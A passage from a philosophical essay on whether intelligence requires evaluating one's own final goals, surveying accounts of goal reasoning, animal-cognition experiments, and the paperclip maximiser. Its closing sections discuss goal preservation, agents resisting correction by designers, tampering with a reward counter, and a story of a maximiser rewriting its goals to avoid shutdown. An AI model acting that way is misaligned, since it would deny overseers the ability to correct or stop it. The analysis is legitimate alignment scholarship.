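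The first two models keep the regress but move its end point further back. In the third, premise 4 is false. Schmidtz argues that the circle is harmless because its links are factual claims, such as the claim that having something to live for helps people survive. Bernard Williams had insisted that at least one reason must be given without a further reason. Schmidtz thinks this treats a starting point as a building's foundation, when it could be more like a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind.

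An instrumentalist needn't object to any of the steps, because Schmidtz explicitly uses only means-end reasoning. But the circle supports too many goals. A man who finds that revenge gives him something to live for could justify both his revenge and his survival in the same way. Schmidtz does narrow the range of goals. People already want to survive and to be good at what they do, without having chosen to, and they can reject a career that would be deadly or beyond their abilities. But Kate's reasoning could equally have led her to dentistry. It shows that she was sensible to acquire a final goal, but not that surgery was worth pursuing.

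### Learning what is worth wanting

Elijah Millgram, the editor of a collection of papers on practical reasoning, thinks that people learn what is worth wanting from experience. A person tries something and finds it better or worse than she expected. She treats her pleasure or discomfort as evidence of whether it was worth doing, though that evidence may be misleading. After enough cases, she draws a general conclusion and takes up or drops a goal because of it.

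Suppose a man has always meant to retire to the coast and do nothing. He rents a cottage there for a month to try it. The afternoons drag, and his best day is one he spends helping a neighbour repair a boat. He concludes that he wants company and something to do, and gives up the plan. His goal was to do nothing, and the cottage let him do that, so his reason can't be that the plan failed to achieve his goal.

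Millgram's account denies premise 2, because the man's boredom was not one of his goals and yet it gave him a reason to change them. (A moral realist would deny the same premise for a different reason, holding that some things are worth pursuing whatever anybody wants.)

A reply can be built from Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001). Fehige defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that people's choice of means can be more or less rational, but their ends cannot. His idea of an end is broad. Roughly, something is dear to a person's heart if she would be pleased when she pictured it fully. A plumber busy with a dripping tap isn't thinking about his children, but they are still dear to him because of how he would feel if he did. On this view, doing nothing was never really an end for the man at the cottage. He had failed to picture it properly, and during the month he learned a fact about himself.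 Simon similarly observed that people who visit car dealers to find out about the cars also learn about their own tastes.

This reply is hard to refute with a counterexample, because the instrumentalist can always say that the new goal was there all along. But it concedes that a person can sincerely describe his final goal and be wrong about it, and that experience and thought can correct him. To deal with misleading pleasures, such as enthusiasm caused by a drug, Fehige suggests asking what the person would feel when calm, sober and awake. Somebody who asks that about her own ambition is doing most of what the test means by evaluation, even if an instrumentalist would call it something else.

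### Fitting goals to one another

A fourth account treats a person's goals as a network rather than a chain. The goals support and obstruct one another, and the person can judge each by how well it fits with the rest. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a family of views on which practical reason concerns the coherence of attitudes such as intentions, much as theoretical reason concerns the coherence of beliefs.

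A woman who loves climbing high mountains also wants to see her children grow up and to be honest with her husband. She notices that she has been playing down the risks whenever he asks about a trip. Climbing now conflicts with both of the other goals, which don't conflict with each other. She could give up climbing, keep to safer routes, or tell him the truth and accept the arguments. If she chooses the safer routes and finds she no longer enjoys them, she has to reconsider. She might have compromised on any of the three goals, and none had automatic priority over the others.

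This denies premise 4, as Schmidtz's third model does, but it doesn't require any particular circle. Today the woman judges climbing by considering honesty and the children, and another day she might ask whether complete honesty is worth the harm it does to the family.

The instrumentalist can reply that the woman is trying to satisfy as many of her desires as she can, giving more weight to the strong ones. She could put all three goals into one utility function and choose whatever scored highest. But Simon pointed out that once somebody has assigned a utility to every outcome, she has in effect already compared her values. He also thought that real people have no such function. Someone choosing a car thinks of some of her values and forgets others, so her choices are often inconsistent. If he is right, the woman has no fixed weights to look up. She has to work out how much climbing matters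 to her, and the utility function leaves out that reasoning.

A more serious difficulty is that goals can be coherent and still be terrible. In Simon's example, reasoning reveals a conflict between helping "us" and hurting "them" only to someone who already thinks that "they" have rights. A person who has never cared about outsiders has no goal that their suffering conflicts with. An agent can use coherence to correct a goal only by checking it against its other goals, and an agent with just one goal is already as coherent as possible.

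### Consequences for the test

If the regress holds without exception, anyone who evaluates a goal relies on another goal that she has not evaluated. If the strong version requires a system to be able to evaluate every goal it relies on, then humans fail along with the maximiser, and the test can't distinguish between them. Supporters of that version therefore need at least one of the four accounts to work all the way to the end of the chain. Schmidtz's third model and the coherence view are the most promising, but both justify goals by their relation to one another, which a defender of the regress rejects.

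If the strong version requires only that a system can revise some of its final goals, humans can pass even if the regress argument is sound. The climber can question her climbing without questioning her commitment to her children. An instrumentalist may object that a goal judged by other goals was never final, but Schmidtz points out that a goal can be both final and instrumental. Someone may run two miles both for the sake of running and for her health. If her doctor told her that running was doing her health no good, she might still run, but less often. She would be judging something she wants to do for its own sake by its effect on her health.

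A machine could reason about its final goals only if its design allowed it, and what it would need depends on the account of how such reasoning works. To make a goal more specific, it would need a goal that its designers had stated loosely, other goals for the specific version to fit with, and the ability to notice which of its goals a situation affects.

To follow Schmidtz's account, a machine would need a goal of acquiring goals, and a new goal would have to keep driving it after the search ended. A program could meet both conditions by drawing a goal at random whenever it was idle and pursuing it from then on for its own sake, but nobody would think it had judged anything. The machine would also have to compare the possible goals by something it already cared about.

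Learning from experience would require feedback that the machine did not calculate from its present goal. A count of paperclips can't provide this, since it measures only success at that goal. The machine would need some other reaction to running a paperclip factory, one that could be bad even while the count was rising, and it would have to be able to change its goal in response. Its designers would have to decide what it reacted to, but people don't choose what bores them either. A machine that learns its objective from human behaviour does have outside feedback, though people may then be doing the evaluating.

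A machine's goals could correct one another only if it had several and its design left their relative importance partly open. If their weights were fixed, it could trade paperclips against staples for ever without having to decide how much either mattered.

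## How the test sorts automata, animals and humans

People can explain why they do things, which makes it fairly easy to tell when a surgeon or a stamp collector is reasoning about a goal. A wasp can't explain itself, so an observer has to judge from its behaviour which of the five operations it performs. It isn't obvious that a thermostat even has a goal.

### Thermostats

A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Whether it wants the room to be warm depends on what counts as wanting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an unusually generous answer in *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker intended, so one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without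 knowing whether it has a battery or a spring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour in a wide range of cases, the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

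The method works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. It also seems to work on a lectern, if one supposes that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excluded the lectern because everybody already knew it would stay put. He included the thermostat, but only barely. Its half a dozen beliefs are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism with a different sensor and switch could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it could also see people shivering, knew that Winnipeg is cold in December and bought its own fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and it would be more natural to say it had beliefs about the temperature of the room.

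The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which leaves open what it is to have a goal. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used Dennett's idea to fill this gap. According to Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton's answer was that a system seeks a goal when it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. A resident does best to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the temperature steady, but a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts, so the thermostat has a goal for the resident and not for the technician. Dennett did not want his own view to go that far. He thought people were free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it worked was an objective fact.

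A stricter condition would exclude the thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* points out that an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and that no single chemical explanation is likely to cover just those cases. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. One simple mechanism explains every movement of a thermostat's switch, so saying that the thermostat wants something adds nothing. Sutton (2001), in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed a similar contrast from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water stops for good if it meets an upturned jar, whereas a frog keeps trying until it finds a way round. Sutton called the thermostat "slightly mindlike", but it has only one thing to try, so it is closer to the bubble than to the frog.

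The thermostat fails the goal-reasoning test whether or not it has a final goal. Even if it has one, it has no alternative means to choose between and no description of the goal that it could use for anything else. A visitor can change the goal by turning the dial, and the thermostat will pursue the new one with no sign that it ever had another.

### The wasp at her burrow

A digger wasp paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in for her larvae to eat. Philosophers and computer scientists tell a story in which an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again instead of pulling the cricket straight in. The experimenter repeats this forty times, and she does the same each time. Hofstadter coined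 the word "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name, for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett retold the story over thirty years, partly to discuss the fear that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote back to its source and found that the wasps had never been so consistent. Dennett and Hofstadter took it from Wooldridge, an engineer who compared the behaviour to a computer's subroutines. One of the books Wooldridge listed as a reference, by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, contains the forty repetitions. He left out an American wasp, described in the same paragraph of that book, that dragged her prey straight into the burrow after it had been moved several times.

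The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who ran the original experiment, reported in 1879 that one wasp kept going until he lost patience. He then tried a second colony of the same species some distance away, where the wasps saw through the trick after two or three moves. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions. He believed that God had created each species with its behaviour, and he used his insects to argue against evolution.

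Later results vary widely. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a single American wasp on three days, and she stopped inspecting after four moves on two of the days and seven on the other. The Dutch ethologist Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from another species, and Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from a close relative of that species. In a much more systematic study in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to as many as 15 places around the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten stopped inspecting and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

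The visit also has a use. Some wasps turn round during it so that they can grip the prey, and Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position stops it from getting stuck in the burrow. Teschner also watched a wasp whose nest was on a steep slope, so her caterpillar kept sliding away on its own. After six failures, the wasp took hold of it by the middle, braked it with her legs above the hole while she turned round, and pulled it in. The wasps that Baerends studied check the larva and its remaining food in each nest, then adjust how many caterpillars they bring for the rest of that day and even the next.

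Wasps are flexible enough about means that whether they plan is an open question, but the corrections to the cricket story don't show that they evaluate their goals. A wasp that pulled the cricket straight into its burrow every time would be a more efficient parent, but nobody has reported a wasp reconsidering whether to reproduce.

### Rats that go off their food

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces some, or because it has pressed so often that being in the cage is enough to trigger the habit. The difference shows only once the rat no longer wants the food, when a rat acting from habit keeps pressing anyway.

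Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then made one group averse to the food it had worked for, by pairing it with an injection that made the rats ill, and made a control group averse to the free food in the same way. When the rats returned to the lever, it produced no food, so they could not learn from pressing it that it led to a food they now disliked. The first group still pressed less than the control group. A second experiment, which alternated the two foods within each session, gave the same result. The rats had apparently combined their knowledge that pressing produced this food with their separately learned aversion to it.

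With enough practice the effect can disappear, and a rat will press for a pellet it would refuse if offered it. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded responses can create a habit. But in one of his laboratory's experiments, rats were still sensitive to the value of the food after roughly 1,054 rewarded responses. They could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone played, and half the tones brought nothing. When every tone brought a pellet, the rats formed habits. Bouton thinks rats pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. Psychologists can identify these habits only indirectly, and Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that there is still no established positive test for one.

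A rat that stops pressing a lever because the food has gone bad is planning in a simple way, since it has dropped a means that no longer leads to anything it wants. It must represent the food and expect a pellet, but it can do so without representing its goal as a goal or thinking about the fact that it wants one.

The value of the food also changed for the rat with the injection, but not because the rat weighed anything up. The experimenters changed what it liked by making it sick, much as a programmer might change a machine's objective by editing it. Other experiments look more like goal revision. Rats that learned to press a lever for pellets while hungry, and were then tested when full, pressed less only if they had already eaten those pellets on a full stomach. They had to learn from experience that the pellets were less appealing when they were full, like the man who had to spend a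 month at the coast to learn that he disliked doing nothing.

### Tomorrow's breakfast

Some psychologists have held that only humans can act for a future need that differs from what they want now. A cat waiting at a mouse hole is already hunting, so its patience doesn't show that it can plan for a hunger it doesn't yet have. Whether other animals can do this matters to the goal-reasoning test because preparing for a future desire would seem to require some representation of it.

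Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, tested this with birds that hide food and come back for it. Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007) describes how eight jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one with breakfast and one without, and could eat freely for the rest of the day. During training they had only powdered food, which they couldn't hide. Then one evening they unexpectedly got whole items. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, reports that they hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, although they weren't hungry and had never been rewarded for hiding food in the right place. In another experiment the two compartments supplied different breakfasts, and the jays tended to hide each food where it would be missing.

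The first result has a simple alternative explanation. The birds had been hungry in one compartment, so being near it might have made them feel like hiding food. That doesn't explain the second result, because both compartments had provided breakfast. Both results could be explained by a different rule, which is to hide more of any food in places where that food had been scarce. A bird following this rule would seem to plan even if it never thought about the next day. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021) describes experiments designed to distinguish this rule from planning in a related species. The jays spread their food evenly over the available places, which neither hypothesis had predicted.

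Correia and colleagues, also in 2007, looked more directly at future desires. They let scrub-jays eat one food until they tired of it, then let them hide both that food and another. Before some of the birds retrieved their stores, the experimenters fed them the other food until they tired of that instead. Over several trials, these birds shifted towards hiding the food they didn't currently want but would want later. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* recounts an objection by Suddendorf and Corballis that the birds had not come to prefer storing the food that would become more desirable.

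There are other reasons for doubt. Scrub-jays hide stones when they have no suitable food, so much of their hiding must be compulsive. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (2014) found that they hid as much food when they would get it back after 49 hours as when they would get it back after one. They may not mind waiting, or they may be unaware of the delay. The 2025 review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that an attempt to reproduce the breakfast result with Canada jays failed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) nevertheless counts the work on Eurasian and scrub-jays as clear evidence that some animals can act against their current desires. It adds that squirrel monkeys succeeded at a similar task, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to have failed.

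The evidence for planning in apes is stronger. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, first taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a treat out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from a selection of tools, and sent it to a waiting room. An hour later, the ape could use the apparatus only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back. The apes managed this more often than expected from a baseline condition, and in a second experiment they did so after 14 hours.

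The apes might have carried the tool only because they had come to associate it with treats. To check, the experimenters rewarded other apes just for bringing a tool back, with nothing to use it on, and those apes did worse. *Why might animals remember?* (2024) describes a similar study in which chimpanzees and orangutans sometimes chose the useful tool over an immediate reward. Apes can also use one tool to get another in chains of up to five steps. These results are good evidence that apes plan, but weaker evidence that they foresee desires they don't yet have, because they presumably liked the treats all along.

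### Monkeys that know when they have forgotten

An animal might be able to examine its own mind even if it can't imagine tomorrow's appetite. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember*, Hampton (2001) showed each of two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, usually let it choose whether to take a memory test. The monkey got a peanut for picking out the same picture, nothing for picking the wrong one, and a pellet, which it liked less than a peanut, for declining the test. On some trials it had to take the test. Both monkeys did better on the tests they had chosen than on the ones they had to take, so they seem to have declined when they had forgotten. They also declined more often when Hampton had not shown them a picture.

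The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks results like these have a simpler explanation. A monkey with a faint memory has only a weak expectation that touching any particular picture will bring it a peanut, which makes the certain pellet more attractive. On this account, the monkey has stronger and weaker beliefs about pictures and food, but no beliefs about its own memory. This is hard to rule out by experiment, because a monkey can only report on its memory by choosing between things it wants.

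Who is right matters less for the goal-reasoning test. A student who realises she has forgotten a formula has learned something about her own mind, but nothing about whether chemistry is worth studying. Hampton's monkeys preferred peanuts to pellets throughout, and at most they used knowledge of their own memories to get more peanuts. A paperclip maximiser would also have reason to keep track of what it had forgotten, because this could help it make more paperclips.

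### Children and adults

Atance and Meltzoff (2006), in *Preschoolers' Current Desires Warp Their Choices for the Future*, asked children aged three to five whether they would like pretzels or water. Most wanted pretzels. Other children first ate pretzels until they were thirsty, and most of these asked for water, even when they were choosing for tomorrow, when they would no longer be thirsty. Even five-year-olds made this mistake, and adults may make a similar one when they shop while hungry.

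If the favourable reading of the scrub-jay experiments is right, the jays did better than these children at a very similar task. Yet a five-year-old can say what she wants, guess what her brother wants and explain people's actions by their desires, and no jay has shown any sign of that. So planning for a need one doesn't yet feel is poor evidence of how well a creature can reason about its goals. A bird might have evolved to do it in only one part of its life, and a child who understands what wanting is can still be bad at predicting what she will want.

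Adults often give up goals. Psychologists call this goal adjustment, and Riddell and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the research in 2025. Much of this research concerns people who run into difficulties. A runner whose injury won't heal, for example, may give up on a marathon and take up swimming, but still think the marathon would be worth running. This change is closer to planning than to evaluation, so counting how often people drop goals overstates how often they evaluate them.

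Leo Tolstoy is a much clearer case. He wrote in *A Confession* that, at the height of his success, he began to ask what would follow if he became more famous than Shakespeare, and had no answer. He no longer saw why more fame mattered, though nothing prevented him from achieving it. He went on writing, but turned much of his effort to religion and ethics, and gave up the copyright on his later work. He had judged an ambition that had driven him for years and acted on that judgement, even if, as an instrumentalist would say, he had wanted a meaningful life all along.

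### The cases compared

In this table, "disputed" means some evidence exists for an operation but a simpler explanation is still plausible. "No evidence" does not mean that anyone has shown the operation to be absent.

| Case | Planning subgoals | Representing the final goal | Arbitrating | Evaluating | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
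| Digger wasp | Disputed | No evidence | Disputed | No evidence | No evidence |
| Rat | Shown | No evidence | Disputed | No evidence | No evidence |
| Scrub-jay | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No evidence | No evidence |
| Monkey | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No evidence | No evidence |
| Great ape | Shown | Disputed | Disputed | No evidence | No evidence |
| Child of three to five | Shown | Shown | Disputed | No evidence | No evidence |
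| Adult human | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown for some goals | Shown for some goals |

Every animal that has to eat without being eaten must trade off these aims, but it could do so with fixed weights set by evolution, so arbitration between goals is disputed for every animal down to the wasp. The scrub-jay scores lower than the rat on planning only because the experiments on it were more ambitious. Adult humans get a qualified "shown" for evaluation because people who accept the regress argument would say that nobody can evaluate the final goal in the chain.

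### Awkward results

A newborn baby cries when it is hungry and sucks when something touches its lips. It does nothing that would pass even the weak version of the test, whereas an adult chimpanzee does much better. Supporters of the test can accept this, since their claim is about full intelligence, which babies aren't born with. It would be a mistake to count abilities the baby will have later, because a machine might also acquire new abilities later. A sleeping adult differs from the baby because he already has the ability, even though he isn't using it, just as a French speaker still knows French while asleep.

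People who never question their aims are a more serious problem for the test. A man might take over his father's farm, run it extremely well for fifty years, and never ask whether he should be farming. He might read the weather better than the forecasters and be able to repair anything with an engine. If the test implies that he is not fully intelligent, many people would conclude that the test is flawed.

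The usual reply is that the test asks for an ability, and the farmer may have an ability he never uses. This is right, but it needs evidence, because otherwise anybody could say the same of the paperclip maximiser. There is plenty of evidence for the farmer. He once gave up shooting because he no longer saw the point of it. He thinks his neighbour is wasting his life trying to get into parliament, and can explain why. If his daughter told him that she didn't want the farm, he would probably lie awake wondering what it had all been for. He could do all of this without ever having examined farming itself. A paperclip maximiser might also judge how others spend their time, but only by how many paperclips they produced.

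Some people may be unable to question a particular aim because of how they grew up or because the aim is tied to an illness. Most of them can still question other aims, so they pass if the strong version of the test requires only the ability to revise some final goals.

Single-minded geniuses raise the same difficulty more acutely, because a narrow purpose may be part of what makes them so good. The chess champion Bobby Fischer reportedly said that all he ever wanted to do was play chess. After he won the world title in 1972, he did not play another competitive game for twenty years. He had quarrelled with the authorities about the conditions for defending the title, so he may not have decided that chess wasn't worth playing. But his case shows that we can learn little about whether a person could give something up from how devoted he is to it.

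A harder case is an imaginary mathematician whose brain can't produce the thought that mathematics, or anything else she cares about, might not be worthwhile. The test places her below an ordinary person who once thought about whether his piano lessons were worthwhile and gave them up, even though she is better at mathematics. Some readers will find that absurd. Others will think she lacks something, however good her theorems are, and the examples can't settle which view is right.

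### A line or a gradient

Whether intelligence has a threshold is an old problem that doesn't depend on the goal-reasoning test. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo describes intelligent systems as those that behave, often enough, in general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive ways. Because generality and flexibility are matters of degree, one could say that nearly every living thing is intelligent, though plants and bacteria only slightly. Coelho Mollo prefers a vague threshold, which scientists would set wherever it is useful to start calling things intelligent.

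The weak version of the test seems to sort animals by degree. Planning begins at no obvious point between the wasp with the sliding caterpillar and the ape with its five-step chain, and an animal could represent its own desires in more or less detail. The middle and strong versions come closer to drawing a line between humans and everything else, because all the clear cases of evaluation are human.

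That line may partly reflect how people look for evaluation. The best evidence of it is somebody weighing considerations for and against a goal, which people do mostly in words. An elephant that questioned its goals would have trouble communicating this. Coelho Mollo argues that an account of intelligence should not favour one species in advance. The definition of evaluation mentions no species, but the available evidence for it strongly favours creatures that can talk. An experimenter could look for an animal that gave up something it was good at and had always enjoyed, with no change in the reward, its health or the alternatives, but critics could still reasonably attribute the change to boredom.

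Humans also differ in how many of their goals they can examine, how much it takes to make them start, and how long they need to change afterwards. A teenager may be able to question her parents' religion but need another ten years before she can question her wish to be popular. So the middle and strong versions of the test give at best a rough division between those who pass and those who fail, and those who pass do so to different degrees.

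The five operations also don't form a single sequence in which each requires the one before. Rats plan, but there is little sign that they represent their own goals. A thirsty four-year-old can say what she wants but still plans badly for tomorrow. A paperclip maximiser would plan better than any human, but might be no better than a wasp at considering what its plans are for.

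## What a paperclip maximiser would conclude about its own goal

According to an argument from 2010, a paperclip maximiser can remain one only if it never asks why it makes paperclips. If it asks, it may find that paperclips serve some greater good, in which case that good was its real goal and paperclips were only a means. Or it may find that making paperclips is pointless and that there is something better to do, in which case it stops. People, by contrast, often ask what their lives are for.

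### The missing outcome

The dilemma leaves out a third outcome. The machine could ask why it makes paperclips, find no further reason, and carry on, because lacking a further reason for a goal isn't a reason against it. Similarly, the stamp collector ran out of answers when his friend kept asking why his family mattered, but he still cared about them.

This is easy to miss because people usually stop doing things they find pointless. A clerk who learns that nobody reads her weekly report will stop writing it so she can go home early. But she can call the report pointless only because she cares about other things, such as being useful and seeing her family. The maximiser cares only about paperclips, so it would judge making them more worthwhile than anything else.

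A common objection is that the dilemma is a tautology, like saying that if a paperclip maximiser isn't a paperclip maximiser, then it isn't one. That is a fair description of the first half. If the machine wanted a greater good all along, somebody had described it wrongly. (Even this doesn't strictly follow, because the machine could want paperclips both for their own sake and for a greater good, just as Schmidtz's runner runs for both pleasure and health.) The second half does make a prediction, but only by assuming that the machine has some standard of worth besides paperclips, which by description it doesn't have.

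### Why it would keep the goal

Suppose that something prompts the machine to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses this case to explain why it would probably stick to paperclips. With some numbers added, the reasoning goes as follows:

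1. To choose between the two goals, the machine needs a criterion for what makes one better.
2. It is only considering a change and has not made one, so its criterion is still the number of paperclips.
3. It predicts that if it keeps its goal, there will eventually be 1,000,000 paperclips. If it switches, its future self will spend its time restoring wetlands, and there will only ever be the 1,000 it has already made.
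4. Since 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, it keeps its goal.

In the notation of expected utility, the machine keeps its goal whenever

$$\sum_o P(o \mid \text{keep})\,u(o) \;>\; \sum_o P(o \mid \text{switch})\,u(o).$$

The same function $u$, which counts paperclips, appears on both sides. The new goal affects only the probabilities on the right, because it changes what the machine will do after the switch. A machine that had already switched would value the wetlands well above the lost paperclips, but the machine deciding whether to switch gives that valuation no weight.

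This tendency is called goal preservation. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would have it, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions work towards it too. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark illustrates the idea by asking whether anyone would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones. Most people would refuse, even if they knew they would be content afterwards.

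A paperclip maximiser would keep its goal because it calculates that doing so will produce more paperclips than changing it, so it needs no lock on its code or feeling of loyalty to paperclips. With different estimates of how many paperclips each option would produce, it could decide to change the goal.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

The calculation also depends on how the machine is built. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can rewrite their own utility functions at any step. Each agent's utility function gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, multiplying each by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The three kinds differ in which utility function they use to score the future and in whether they account for the fact that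 changing themselves will change how they act.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. A realistic agent scores every step by the utility function it has now. If $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $u_{k+1}$ is the function the agent holds after that step, they maximise the expected values of these two sums:

$$\text{hedonistic: } \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}u_{k+1}(h_k) \qquad\qquad \text{realistic: } \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}u_1(h_k)$$

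The paper's example is a machine that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the machine type a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens on the board. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the highest total any agent could get is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A hedonistic agent can get this maximum by typing the command. It would then have no interest in winning and, at worst, would care only about surviving and preventing anyone from restoring its old utility function.

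A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because it scores its future by chess results and can see that its future self would otherwise stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent starts by choosing perfectly according to the realistic rule, every later version of it will also choose perfectly by the original utility function. In the proof, the agent rejects any successor that would sometimes act worse by the original function, because that successor has a lower expected score, and each successor then chooses its own successor in the same way. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

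An ignorant agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but it predicts that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It is therefore indifferent to changes in its own goals and could change them by accident. An ignorant paperclip maximiser might melt down the memory chip that stores its goal, expecting to gain enough metal for a few paperclips and carry on as before.

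| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Expects a change to itself to alter its later actions? | Attitude to changing its goal | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either way | Seeks an easier goal | Caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Indifferent | Damaging itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Avoids harmful changes | Resisting correction by its designers |

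Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result. It described an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement, and showed that this agent would never change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that this proves only that at least one of the best ways for an agent to act leaves its goal unchanged, which is true even of ignorant agents. Their own theorem shows that every best way for a realistic agent to act leaves its goal unchanged. However, the theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do, and it does not cover tampering with the evidence. A realistic machine whose goal was a high reading on a paperclip counter could keep that goal for ever and still tamper with the counter to raise the reading.

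Intelligence isn't enough to guarantee goal preservation. A hedonistic agent can be extremely good at getting what it wants, and one of the easiest ways to do that is to switch to a goal that is easier to satisfy. The paperclip maximiser in the story is a realistic agent, because it wants there to be paperclips and understands that its future behaviour will affect how many there are. Engineers who set out to build one might get a hedonistic machine instead. That machine wouldn't evaluate its goals either, since it would choose the easiest goal to satisfy without considering whether it was worth satisfying.

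### How much of this is true by definition

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems are worth more than office supplies by some more fundamental measure, and change its goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal could never have been to maximise paperclips. It must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

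This answer is uncomfortably close to the first half of the 2010 dilemma. Both protect a claim about paperclip maximisers by saying that any machine that changes its goal was never one. Anybody could explain away any change of goal in this way. A forum discussion called *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* suggests that an agent that wants cups and later wants paperclips has a single unchanging goal of "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". By that reasoning, Tolstoy never changed his goals either, because his goal was always to seek fame until about the age of fifty and religion after that.

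If every change can be redescribed like this, the claim that the maximiser would never change its final goal is meaningless. It has content only if someone specifies the goal beforehand and then checks whether that goal predicts what the machine does. Everitt and colleagues specify the first utility function before the agent acts. Häggström's answer is right about a machine whose utility function counts only paperclips, but an observer who had merely watched a machine make paperclips for ten years could not know that it was that kind of machine.

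### Offers it should accept

Even a realistic maximiser would sometimes give up its goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, containing $10^{17}$ paperclips, and the two of them will protect ecosystems everywhere else. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

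It doesn't need to trust the kidnapper much. Suppose that the threat is milder, and refusing would still leave $10^6$ paperclips in the world. Suppose too that if the maximiser obeys and the kidnapper breaks its promise, there will be none. If $p$ is the probability that the kidnapper keeps its promise, switching is better when

$$p \times 10^{17} > 10^{6}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 10^{-11}.$$

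So the maximiser should give up its goal even if it thinks the chance of getting the heap is only one in fifty billion. This makes it very easy to exploit, because almost anybody can make a promise with that much chance of being true. The result depends on the machine valuing every extra paperclip as much as the last. If its utility function were capped at a million paperclips, it would refuse, because refusing would already guarantee it a million.

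Häggström adds that the maximiser would give in to blackmail under the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, but seemingly not under the newer and more controversial functional decision theory. Part of the motivation for the newer theory is that an agent known to refuse blackmail gives others no reason to blackmail it.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) collect many cases of this kind. They think three conditions will hold in most of them: the machine expects that adopting a new utility function will better serve its old one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see what its utility function is.

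In one story, a maximiser about as intelligent as a human realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would know that. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, so that it would keep the promise. Later it makes its code easier to read so that people can check this. The change is worthwhile by its original goal, because it would make no paperclips if it were turned off.

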